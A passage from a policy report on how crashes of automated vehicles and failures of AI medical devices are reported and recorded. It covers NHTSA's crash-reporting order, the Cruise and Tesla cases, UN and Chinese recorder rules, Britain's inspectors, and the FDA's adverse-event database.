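A clause on logs or investigations could still enter the new instrument, but Russia or the United States could veto it. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to work outside the convention. The German technology news site Heise mentions a hope, in connection with REAIM, a series of international meetings on the responsible military use of AI, that governments might agree on a database of military AI incidents. Willing states could start one without Russia's consent, though each government would presumably choose which of its own incidents to enter.

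## Automated vehicles in the United States: crash reports, Cruise and Tesla

Unlike the Pentagon, car companies in the United States must report individual incidents to an outside regulator, often within days. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can order recalls and fine manufacturers. It issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in June 2021. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that the older rules required manufacturers to report a fatal crash only if someone had made a claim or alleged a defect. Those reports came quarterly and did not identify cars with automation.

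The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving, at least in certain places and conditions. A "Level 2" driver-assistance system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. Despite its name, the Full Self-Driving software that Tesla sells to car owners is a Level 2 system, like the company's older Autopilot.

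### From crash to report

The current version of NHTSA's order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), requires crash reports only from the companies it names, not from drivers or car dealers. In May 2026 it named 106 companies, including carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers such as Nvidia. One is comma.ai, a small company that develops openpilot, driver-assistance software that people add to cars they already own. According to Lambert's *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (2026), NHTSA began investigating openpilot in September 2026 after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured eleven.

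A named company must report a crash if it happened on a public road, the system was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended, and the consequences were serious enough. A vehicle can count as "involved" in a crash without touching anything, for instance if its sudden braking allegedly caused another car to crash.

The 30-second rule exists because a system can hand back control, or a driver can take over, just before impact. A company that looked only at the moment of impact could leave such crashes out. Failed attempts to switch the system on also count, since the driver may have thought the car was driving itself. The rule is deliberately broad, so a crash can be reported even if the software did not cause it.

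| Most serious consequence | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a person taken to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
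| Smaller damage, where the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Smaller damage, where another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

The reporting deadline is counted from when the company receives "notice", which can be a signal from the car, a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a newspaper article. The company must report even if it has not verified the claim or disagrees with it. If it later learns something materially new about a serious crash, it must send an update by the 15th of the following month, but it does not have to seek out more information. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost the company up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

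The order does not cover near misses, so a company would not have to tell NHTSA if its robotaxi failed to detect a child and missed her by a few inches. The order also does not require vehicles to record data or companies to keep what is recorded. Companies state on the form what data are available, and NHTSA can demand the data in a later investigation.

### What NHTSA relaxed in 2025

NHTSA loosened the order with a third amendment, which took effect on 16 June 2025. At the start of the second Trump administration there had been speculation that the agency would repeal the order, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). Companies now have five days, rather than one, to report a death, a hospital visit or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. They previously had to send an update after ten days, but now must do so only if they learn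 something new. They no longer have to report driver-assistance crashes in which a tow-away was the only qualifying consequence, or minor crashes in which another vehicle hit a robotaxi. They also no longer have to file a monthly statement when they have nothing to report.

NHTSA justified the longer deadline by saying that its staff often did not follow up on reports for several days and that most companies called the agency promptly about a notable crash. The second reason is probably true, but a prompt account can be incomplete. Cruise met NHTSA the morning after its most notable crash and left out the most serious part of what had happened.

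The amendment also ended most double reporting. Previously, a carmaker and the developer of its software might both have had to report the same crash. Now one report is enough unless the other company has materially different information. NHTSA found that the duplicates added little and sometimes caused confusion, but a second report can reveal something the first left out.

The order was still in force in 2026. In a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA kept the requirements unchanged and said it was planning to turn them into a regulation, which would matter because the current version expires in April 2028. NHTSA rejected one commenter's request to exempt driver assistance because those reports had informed numerous investigations. It also rejected requests for near misses, fleet mileage or independent checks on what companies report, mainly because of the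 extra burden.

Federal agencies need approval from the White House budget office before they can require companies to file paperwork. The last approval, from March 2023, ran for three years, and the May notice was a request for "reinstatement", which suggests that the approval had lapsed. A company accused of not reporting during the lapse might try to use it as a defence, though companies have continued to file.

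### Crash counts without mileage

NHTSA expects about 3,700 driver-assistance crash reports and 5,400 automated-driving reports a year. It publishes them as downloadable spreadsheets, which give the public far more information than it gets about any weapon. The number of reports alone is not a sound basis for ranking companies.

Suppose company A reports 60 crashes over 40 million miles driven with its system on, and company B reports 10 over 2 million miles. B's system crashes more than three times as often per mile (5 crashes per million miles, compared with 1.5 for A), even though A reported six times as many crashes. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, even with so few crashes. If crashes happen independently, the 95 percent confidence intervals are roughly 1.1 to 1.9 per million miles for A and 2.4 to 9.2 for B.

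The order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate crash rates from NHTSA's data alone.

Mileage would not be enough either, because companies do not learn of the same share of their crashes. Some cars send data to the manufacturer almost immediately after an airbag deploys, but with others the manufacturer finds out only if the owner complains and mentions that the system was on. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that accompanies the data, warns that a company with better telemetry may report more crashes for this reason alone. If company A learns of only one crash in four, its true total is 240 and its true rate is 6 per million miles, which is worse than B's. The kind of road also matters, since a million motorway miles include far fewer junctions and pedestrians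 than a million city miles.

Tesla accounts for about 85 percent of all driver-assistance reports, nearly 4,000 crashes, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert, who is very critical of the company, concedes that Tesla's customers probably drive more assisted miles than anyone else's. Tesla also gets unusually good data from its cars. A carmaker whose cars record little reports fewer crashes and therefore looks safer on this measure.

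NHTSA responds that the order is meant to give early warning, not to produce a scorecard. The agency can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation. This response is partly fair. A single report of a car driving under a lorry may justify a call to the manufacturer, whatever the mileage. But a gradual rise in crash reports after a software update is also a warning, and NHTSA cannot interpret it without mileage.

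Companies can publish their own mileage and crash rates, but outsiders then have to trust the company's choice of comparison. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) complained of "serious statistical problems" in Tesla's safety figures.

### The missing narratives

A company may ask NHTSA to keep three parts of the form confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain (the roads and conditions the system is designed for), and the narrative, a free-text account of what happened. NHTSA has ruled that everything else on the form is public, apart from personal details. It asks companies to bracket only the words in the narrative that are secret.

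By Lambert's count, Tesla has withheld the narrative in 99.9 percent of its driver-assistance reports, and it has almost always withheld the other two fields too. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold essentially none of their narratives. It is hard to see why a crash description would be a trade secret at Tesla but not at Ford, unless Tesla's narratives contain much more detail about the software.

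The Washington Post sued NHTSA under the Freedom of Information Act for Tesla safety records, but a federal judge in Washington sided mostly with Tesla. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that the court accepted that releasing the narratives and the hardware and software versions would cause competitive harm. The court was not persuaded that NHTSA had shown any harm from releasing the operational-domain field.

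The law on this favours companies that keep everything secret. One test is whether the company normally keeps the information private and the government promised to do the same. The Department of Justice's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025) summarises an earlier case about Tesla's records, in which the requester disputed neither point and argued unsuccessfully that leaks and news stories had already made similar material public. NHTSA has some control over the promise, because it can tell companies in advance that it will publish their answers. It already does this for most of the form and could try the same with the narrative when it writes the planned regulation, although Tesla would probably sue.

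In May 2026, a month after the judgment, Tesla released all 17 narratives about crashes of its robotaxis, which it reports separately under automated driving systems. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* concluded that most of the crashes were not the software's fault, so keeping the narratives secret had partly hurt Tesla. Two of the cars crashed while a remote employee was driving. In one case, after the software failed to move the car forward, the employee took over, turned left and drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. In the other, the employee hit a construction barricade at 9 miles per hour.

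Both crashes were in NHTSA's public data all along, listed under automated driving. Without the narrative, a reader would have blamed the software and missed that remote drivers were crashing the cars. After a third such crash, in Houston, Tesla for the first time entered a remote operator in the field that records who was driving, according to Electrek (2026).

For crashes of privately owned Teslas, journalists have had to work without the narratives, which are missing from the public files. The files still give the city, month, model, speed and time of day. Lambert converts the time to the local zone and looks for a matching fatal crash in the local press. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more matches in November 2026. The method can establish that the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash, but not what it did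 in that time, which is recorded in the missing narrative and in Tesla's log.

### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

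The car's records were good enough for Exponent, an engineering firm that later analysed them for Cruise, to find that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The software was supposed to clear the lane after a side impact, so it pulled the car over. A side camera had the woman's legs in view from the impact to the final stop, but the software did not recognise that a person was trapped.

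The first clip Cruise received that night ended before the dragging, but staff had longer footage within hours. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate its conduct, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company's meetings with officials on 3 October.

Cruise met that day with NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the city and others. Its staff planned to play the video without describing what it showed. In some of the meetings a bad internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Managers were preoccupied with the fact that a human driver had hit the woman first. The company also told journalists this, and did not correct its account once it knew about the dragging.

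NHTSA's order, which was stricter then, required a written report within one day and an update after ten days. Cruise filed both but omitted the dragging from each. The DMV said the video it saw on 3 October ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the second movement from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. The DMV received a full copy on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation by the company.

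The fines were small, totaling about $2.1 million. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, settled with Cruise for $112,500 in June 2024, and NHTSA followed with a $1.5 million fine in September. In November Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid trial if it meets certain conditions. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. It took its whole driverless fleet off the road, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

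NHTSA also required additional reporting from Cruise for at least two years, including its fleet size, the miles it covered and whether anyone was behind the wheel. In 2026, NHTSA declined to require the same exposure data from other companies. The argument that reporting these data is too burdensome is weak for robotaxi operators, which know their mileage precisely. It is stronger for carmakers that receive little data from their customers' cars.

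Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. Even on this generous reading, the written reports were useless on the most important point. Cruise's staff had read the log correctly, but they then decided which part of it was relevant while the company's permits depended on the answer. An inspector with the right to copy the video that night could have seen what the reports left out by watching past the car's first stop.

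A stricter form would probably not have prevented this omission. The order's fields cover damage, airbags and injuries, so a second movement after the crash can be reported only in the narrative. Cruise could also have mentioned the movement in the ten-day update, which NHTSA has since abolished, but did not.

### The data Tesla said it did not have

In Cruise's case, officials at least knew there was a video, but the family of Naibel Benavides Leon did not know for years whether the most important record of her death still existed.

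In April 2019, before NHTSA's order, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a stop sign at the end of the road and hit a parked SUV. Benavides Leon, who was 22, was standing next to the SUV with her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The crash killed her and badly injured him.

In August 2025, the Washington Post reconstructed what had happened to the data. Within minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a package of video and sensor readings and marked its own copy for deletion. A Florida police investigator later took the car's computer to a Tesla service centre for help, and left believing the data were corrupted. When the victims' lawyers asked for the package, Tesla said it did not have it. In 2024 the lawyers hired a hacker known online as greentheonly, who specialises in Tesla's computers.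 He recovered the files marked for deletion from a copy of the car's memory, and found traces showing that Tesla's servers had received them. Tesla then looked again and found its copy.

Tesla's lawyers told the court that the company had handled the matter clumsily but had not hidden anything. They also said the data helped Tesla because it showed that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which stopped the car from braking by itself. The plaintiffs used the same data to argue that the system had detected obstacles ahead and given no warning. On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds. It ordered the company to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The jury had to decide whether the car was defective and whether Tesla had warned drivers adequately, but not why the data had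 gone missing.

Tesla's explanation may well be true, since a large company can lose track of a file. But even an honest failure to find the data would have left the plaintiffs in the same position as a deliberate one. A court order to produce a record achieves little if the company replies that there is no record and nobody outside can check. In this case a check was possible because a copy remained on a damaged computer and someone had the rare skill to read it. Most victims will have neither. Rules elsewhere that require standard recorders or send in independent inspectors reduce the dependence on such luck.

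The two sides interpreted the same recorded data differently, and the jury accepted part of each account. If the data had not been recovered, the jury would have had less evidence to test Tesla's account of its own software.

### Late reports, and reports never filed

A few weeks after the Miami verdict, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's reporting under the order. NHTSA (2025) had noticed that Tesla submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes, although most were due within one or five days of the company receiving notice. Some reports arrived in a single batch and others gradually. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the problem.

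In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), an October letter to Tesla, NHTSA lists more than a hundred suspect reports and asks the company to explain each one. It also asks for a history of every outage since August 2021 that might have affected reporting, including failures in database searches and in the flow of data from the cars. Some of the reports give unusual sources for Tesla's knowledge of the crash. These include an internal review of data processing and the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, which apparently told Tesla about a crash of one of its own cars.

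These details matter because the reporting deadline runs from when the company has notice of a crash. If a car's transmitter fails, the company may not know about the crash, in which case it has not missed the deadline. It is less clear whether Tesla has notice if the data reached its servers but the search software failed to flag them. The order defines notice as information received from any source and in any form, including vehicle reports, so a file that nobody opened could still count. A deadline that ran from the crash itself would avoid this question but would punish carmakers for not reporting crashes they had no way of knowing about.

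NHTSA also asked what Tesla does when a customer or a lawsuit alleges that the system was on but Tesla's data do not support this. Under the order, Tesla should report the allegation anyway. If Tesla first checks its log and drops the claims that do not match, NHTSA learns only of the claims that do, and it cannot see the log. In the Benavides case, Tesla's first search of its records gave the wrong answer.

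The letter cites one crash that Tesla had not reported at all. The crash killed four people, and Tesla blamed a drunk driver. NHTSA learned of it from a newspaper article and asked why there was no report. Tesla may not have had to file one, since the order would not apply if the system had been off for more than 30 seconds before the crash.

The public will probably not see Tesla's full answers. Tesla sent a *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) with its November reply, asking NHTSA to keep the marked material secret "in perpetuity". It argued that competitors would learn how Tesla's cars transmit data and how the company investigates incidents, and that "nefarious actors" could use the reply to smear the brand. NHTSA does not appear to have announced an outcome or a fine.

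NHTSA also draws on sources other than company reports. In a letter to Tesla about its investigation into whether Full Self-Driving breaks traffic laws, NHTSA counted 14 reports under the order that might be relevant, along with 4 media reports and 62 complaints. There were more complaints partly because the order does not require companies to report a car that runs a red light without hitting anything. In May 2026, when several commenters asked for independent verification of the reports, the agency replied that it already compares them with police reports, press coverage and complaints, and that another layer of checking would slow the reports down. Those comparisons can catch a crash that a company failed to report, but they would not have revealed what was on the Cruise video, because the police, the press and the public had not seen it.

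## Recorders and independent inspectors for automated vehicles: the UN, Britain and China

NHTSA can demand a car's data after a crash, but its reporting order doesn't require the car to record any. The United Nations and China have written rules for the recorder. Britain has legislated for inspectors who could demand evidence from manufacturers, though their powers do not appear to be in force yet.

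Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 110 kilometres per hour while its owner answers email. It reaches unexpected roadworks and signals for her to take over. She grabs the wheel, which switches the system off, and the car hits a parked maintenance van, badly injuring a worker. The owner says the car gave her no time to react, and the manufacturer says she was driving.

### What UN Regulation 157 puts on record

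The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive for long stretches on roads that have a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. The original version limited them to 60 km/h. The 2023 version allows 130 km/h and lane changes. Every car with such a system must carry a data storage system for automated driving, or DSSAD. For the motorway crash, the DSSAD would hold roughly these entries:

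| Time | Entry | Reason stored with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | System activated | None needed |
| 14:03:07 | Takeover request | Unplanned event |
| 14:03:11 | System deactivated | Driver overrode the steering |
| 14:03:12 | Crash recorder triggered | None needed |

The DSSAD must also log emergency manoeuvres, severe failures, and each time the car starts to bring itself to a safe stop because the driver has not responded. An investigator must be able to identify the software version running at each event.

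These four entries would settle much of the dispute by showing that the owner had about four seconds' warning and that the system was off when the car hit the van. The last second is harder to judge, because the regulation requires times only to the nearest second. A recorded gap of one second could have lasted anywhere from almost zero to almost two seconds, in which the car could have travelled up to 61 metres. The clock may also be a second out, which matters if investigators want to match the log to traffic camera footage.

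The required entries don't include the car's speed, what its sensors detected or what the owner saw on the display. The speed should be in the crash recorder (the event data recorder), which continuously stores the last few seconds of speed, braking and similar data and saves them if a crash triggers it. The DSSAD logs changes of control whether or not the car crashes. If the car had braked hard and missed the van, the DSSAD would have kept an entry for the emergency manoeuvre, while the crash recorder might have saved nothing. Regulation 157 therefore creates a record of some near misses, though a later entry can eventually overwrite it.

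The UN working group on recorders had a broader aim. *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* (Doherty, 2021), a presentation by one of the group's co-chairs, describes data that investigators can use "to establish the cause of any crash". The entries that Regulation 157 requires are more useful for establishing who was in control than why the system failed to handle the roadworks.

### Reading the recorder after a crash

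Anyone with the right to the data should be able to read the DSSAD through the car's diagnostic port, the socket that garages use, and the manufacturer must supply instructions. The data must survive an impact as severe as those in standard crash tests and remain readable if the car loses main power. A police technician would have a much easier job than the Florida investigator who had to take a Tesla's computer to a Tesla service centre.

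The regulation sets no minimum retention period. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. A footnote mentions a proposed capacity of 2,500 entries, or about six months of use. The manufacturer must protect the data against manipulation, but the regulation doesn't specify how.

National law determines who has the right to read the data. In Germany, the authorities that punish traffic offences can ask for it, and the car's owner must arrange for an injured person to receive the data he needs for a claim. The maintenance worker could therefore get the four entries without first suing the manufacturer. In a country without such a law, he might have no right to connect to the same recorder, even if it were just as easy to read.

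Britain obtains some of the missing detail when it approves these cars. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* tells manufacturers to explain how to download the DSSAD data and how long cars in the UK will retain it.

### The global rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules cover Level 3 systems, which drive by themselves but may ask a person to take over, and higher levels, which include robotaxis. They do not cover driver-assistance systems.

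The forum adopted two texts because countries belong to different treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the first, a UN Regulation, binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan. These countries recognise one another's approvals, so the authority that reviewed a car's safety documents may be in a different country from the crash. The second text is a non-binding template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that each country in this group is expected to start its own process for adopting the template, or explain in writing why it cannot.

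The binding version, numbered 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's members six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management and on in-service monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This is sensible for software that must handle widely varying traffic. But regulators will learn about more of its faults after the cars are on the road, and will depend on manufacturers to report them.

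Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, describes three levels of reporting in the draft. A manufacturer must notify the authority promptly of a critical occurrence, send a short-term report on critical and significant occurrences, and report periodically on wider trends. The motorway crash would probably count as critical because of the worker's injuries.

Some problems would be reportable even without a crash. A proposal for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lists repeated failures to meet the driving requirements. It also lists cases where remote operators depart from the procedures in the safety case, the manufacturer's documented argument that the system is safe. A robotaxi that kept running red lights without hitting anyone could therefore appear in a UN report, but the American order would not require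 a report.

The new rules also call for the recorder to store more data. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes time-stamped events like those in Regulation 157, plus continuous data on the vehicle's movement and sensors around a collision. The experts on recorders agreed to require images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it, according to another document on GlobalAutoRegs. In the motorway case, the images could show whether the van was visible, and the sensor data might show whether the car had detected it.

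This matters even more when nobody is in the driving seat. SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a voluntary engineering standard, points out that the automated system may then be the only witness to a collision. But a fixed recording window can end too early. If a robotaxi stopped for ten seconds after hitting someone and then moved off with the person underneath, the images would miss the second movement unless it triggered a new recording.

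### Britain's inspectors

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a government inspector who specialises in incidents involving automated vehicles, a role that American road-safety law lacks. An inspector investigating the motorway crash could require anyone to provide information, items or material "in any manner the inspector considers appropriate", which would let the inspector ask the manufacturer for a decoded, readable version of a proprietary file. The inspector could also require the manufacturer's engineers to explain where in the file to look.

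The inspector could also forbid anyone to access, move or alter particular evidence. This could stop a company from updating a car's software before anyone had copied the old version. It would not save data that the car automatically deleted minutes after the crash, as the Tesla in the Benavides case was set to do, because the inspector would probably not have heard of the crash by then. Inspectors would also have powers to search premises and seize vehicles, according to the law firm Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

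The inspectors' main purpose is to understand and reduce the risks from automated vehicles. Under section 61 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, establishing blame or liability "is no part of that purpose". This follows the aviation model. One weakness is that the transport secretary would both appoint the inspectors and authorise the vehicles they investigate, so an inspector who found that the government had approved an unsafe system would be criticising their own minister's decision.

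The police could still investigate the owner. Under the Act, a person in the driving seat is generally not liable for how the car drives itself, and Ashfords notes that this protection can extend to unsafe handovers. Prosecutors would need the recorder's times to decide whether she had lost that protection. Section 61 limits the inspectors' purpose but doesn't make the car's data secret, so a court could still want the same four entries.

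The Act separately lets the government make routine data collection and sharing a condition of authorising a vehicle or licensing an operator. According to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary also gets wide powers to demand information, backed by criminal offences and civil penalties. Withholding safety information is an offence, and a more serious one when it is connected to a death or serious injury. If Cruise had briefed British officials under this law and left out the dragging, its managers might have faced prosecution as well as questions about the company's permits.

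Most of this still depends on secondary rules. The government's online text of the Act marks section 61 and all of Part 1, which contains the authorisation and data-sharing scheme, as "prospective", meaning not yet in force or without a settled start date. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. Until then, the police would have to investigate the motorway crash under their existing powers. How much the inspectors can learn about cars that have not crashed will depend on detailed requirements for what companies must share, how fast and in what format.

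### China's compulsory recorders

China issued its compulsory national standard for recorders, *GB 44497-2024* (2024), in August 2024, and it took effect at the start of 2026. It covers what data the recorder must store, how people retrieve it, security, and crash resistance. The draft required recorders in vehicles at Level 3 or above, according to the regulatory news service IGARR's *China* (2023).

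Two more compulsory standards will follow in 2027. From 1 January, rules for driver-assistance systems will include data recording, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems*. From 1 July, a safety standard will apply to Level 3 and Level 4 systems. A Level 4 system can drive without a person ready to take over, at least in certain conditions. China told the UN working party that its national rules build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

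The driver-assistance rule could be the most useful of these in the near term, because far more people own cars with driver assistance than cars that can drive themselves. Neither Regulation 157 nor the new UN rules would require a recorder in a car with only driver assistance.

China has separate rules on incident reports for road tests and trial services. National rules from 2021 require a company to tell provincial and city authorities within 24 hours if a test vehicle is in an accident that kills or seriously injures someone or wrecks a vehicle. The vehicle must save data from at least the 90 seconds before an accident, and the company must keep it for at least a year. If the motorway car had been in such a trial, the recording would have covered the whole sequence, from before the owner switched the system on until the crash.

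China's traffic police decide who was responsible. The company's full written analysis is due within five working days after that decision, so the police may have to assign blame before they receive the most detailed technical account. They can ask for data earlier, but they need to know what to ask for. British inspectors would have the power to demand the technical evidence but no role in assigning blame. The injured worker in China would probably have to rely on the police or a court to obtain the recording.

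### Disputes over reports, privacy and trade secrets

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, supported adopting the UN template but wanted changes before NHTSA used it. In comments to the agency, it objected that "medical attention" for an injury could include buying a bandage at a pharmacy. It also argued that a tow-away is a poor sign of a serious crash, because a minor bump can damage a sensor and leave an automated car undrivable. The Alliance preferred the thresholds in NHTSA's existing order.

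The first complaint is reasonable, and counting only people taken to hospital would fix it. The second is weaker, since NHTSA's order already requires companies to report a crash if an automated driving system was on and a vehicle had to be towed. The Alliance also feared having to report the same event twice. A single form could serve both systems if it had the fields each needs.

Consumer Reports wanted that form to also include whether the car was outside its intended conditions, whether a remote operator was involved, and how many miles the fleet had driven with the system on. It also asked NHTSA to preserve the right of state and local authorities to collect such data. In the Cruise case, California took the robotaxis off the road.

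Carmakers have a stronger argument about lawsuits. The Alliance warned that safety cases, incident reports and recorder data would together create an "extensive evidentiary record" that American plaintiffs could demand. It asked for protection for internal safety analyses, so that plaintiffs could not use an engineer's frank account of a weakness as an admission. There is a case for protecting these analyses, much as aviation protects cockpit recordings. Withholding the times and sensor readings of a crash from the people it injured is harder to justify, because they may have no other way to test the company's account.

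Better recorders reduce privacy. The log required by Regulation 157 contains hardly any information about a journey, and countries can require that the date and time be left out when an investigator reads it together with the crash recorder. The investigator then sees only how many seconds before the crash each event happened. Images are more intrusive because they can capture passers-by, and the Alliance raised similar concerns about systems that track a driver's gaze. Drivers also have reason to wonder how others will use the data. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party agreed that establishing liability was not the main purpose of the DSSAD, but accepted that people could use its data for that.

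Keeping only about fourteen seconds of images limits the intrusion without making the record useless, and restricting access to investigators and the people involved would limit it further. A separate problem is that, although Regulation 157 guarantees a standard way to read its short list of entries, a manufacturer can keep the car's other video and sensor files in a format that only its own software can open. The SAE standard offers a common format for crash data, but manufacturers do not have to use it.

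The UN experts have begun a second phase of work on both texts, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to a document on GlobalAutoRegs. In October 2026 the European Commission put forward a list of possible changes to the monitoring and reporting rules. One would require manufacturers to prepare an emergency plan for a failure that affects a whole fleet at once, according to another GlobalAutoRegs entry.

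## AI medical devices: adverse-event reports without the data behind them

Manufacturers and hospitals in the United States had been reporting injuries from medical devices for more than two decades before NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. The reports go to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices and had authorised at least 1,357 that use AI by early 2026. These include software that looks for tumours in scans, heart monitors and navigation systems for surgeons. They fall under the same reporting rule as other devices, which is designed for events that happen to a particular patient. But software can also become slightly worse for many patients at once, in which case there may be no single event to report.

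### Who reports to the FDA, and when

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | An event that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or one the FDA has asked about | FDA | 5 working days |
| Hospital or similar facility | Death | FDA and the manufacturer | 10 working days |
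| Hospital or similar facility | Serious injury | The manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
| Hospital or similar facility | Malfunction without death or serious injury | Nobody, though it may tell the FDA | None |

These deadlines, listed in FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, run from the day the manufacturer or hospital becomes aware of the event. Unlike NHTSA's order, the malfunction rule covers some near misses. But only the manufacturer has to report them to the FDA, and it may not hear about one unless a hospital complains. Doctors' offices do not have to report any events.

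Manufacturers must investigate each event and try to fill in whatever the hospital left out, according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*. They do not have to report an event if a qualified person, such as a doctor or biomedical engineer, reasonably concludes that the device did not contribute to the harm. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) requires them to keep the reasoning on file.

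The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), after removing trade secrets, patients' personal details and, normally, the hospital's name. The database is incomplete even for ordinary devices. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study of devices in general, which found that the FDA had accepted incomplete, inaccurate and late information from some companies. The researchers estimated that this had hidden at least 12,000 adverse events.

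The system began with hardware such as stents and hip implants, and its standard problem codes still reflect that. Between April and August 2026, the most common code was "Failure to Osseointegrate", meaning that an implant did not bond with the bone. openFDA, the agency's public data service, recorded 172,790 uses of it, along with tens of thousands for breaks, fractures and leaks. "Computer Software Problem" appeared 11,850 times, and a code meaning that no suitable code was available appeared 15,295 times.

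A report that an AI tool missed a tumour would fit under "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings", the second most common code. It is much harder to find a code for a tool that works well on average but badly for one group of patients, or one that worked well until the hospital began treating a different population.

### What the reports on AI devices contain

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 reports in MAUDE from 2010 to 2023 for a set of 823 AI devices. Two products accounted for 594 of them: a bioMérieux laboratory system that identifies microbes, and a DarioHealth blood-glucose monitor that works with a phone app.

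Babic and colleagues write that more than 98 percent of the reports on AI devices concern fewer than five devices, compared with about 85 percent for devices without AI. Their own table, which groups the reports by product code (the FDA's label for a type of device), suggests a lower share, since the four largest codes contain 776 reports, or 82 percent. The reports are heavily concentrated by either figure, but the devices with the most reports are not necessarily the most dangerous. Their makers may simply report more diligently, and MAUDE has no exposure data to turn the counts into rates.

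Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the 1,357 authorised AI medical devices, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, yet neither of the two products with the most adverse-event reports reads medical images.

Many reports also lack basic facts. All 943 left out the location of the event (compared with about 90 percent for medical devices in general), 32 percent left out the date (about 22 percent in general) and 30 percent left out the reporter's occupation (about 13 percent in general). Location matters more for AI than for most hardware, because a model can work well in one setting and fail in another.

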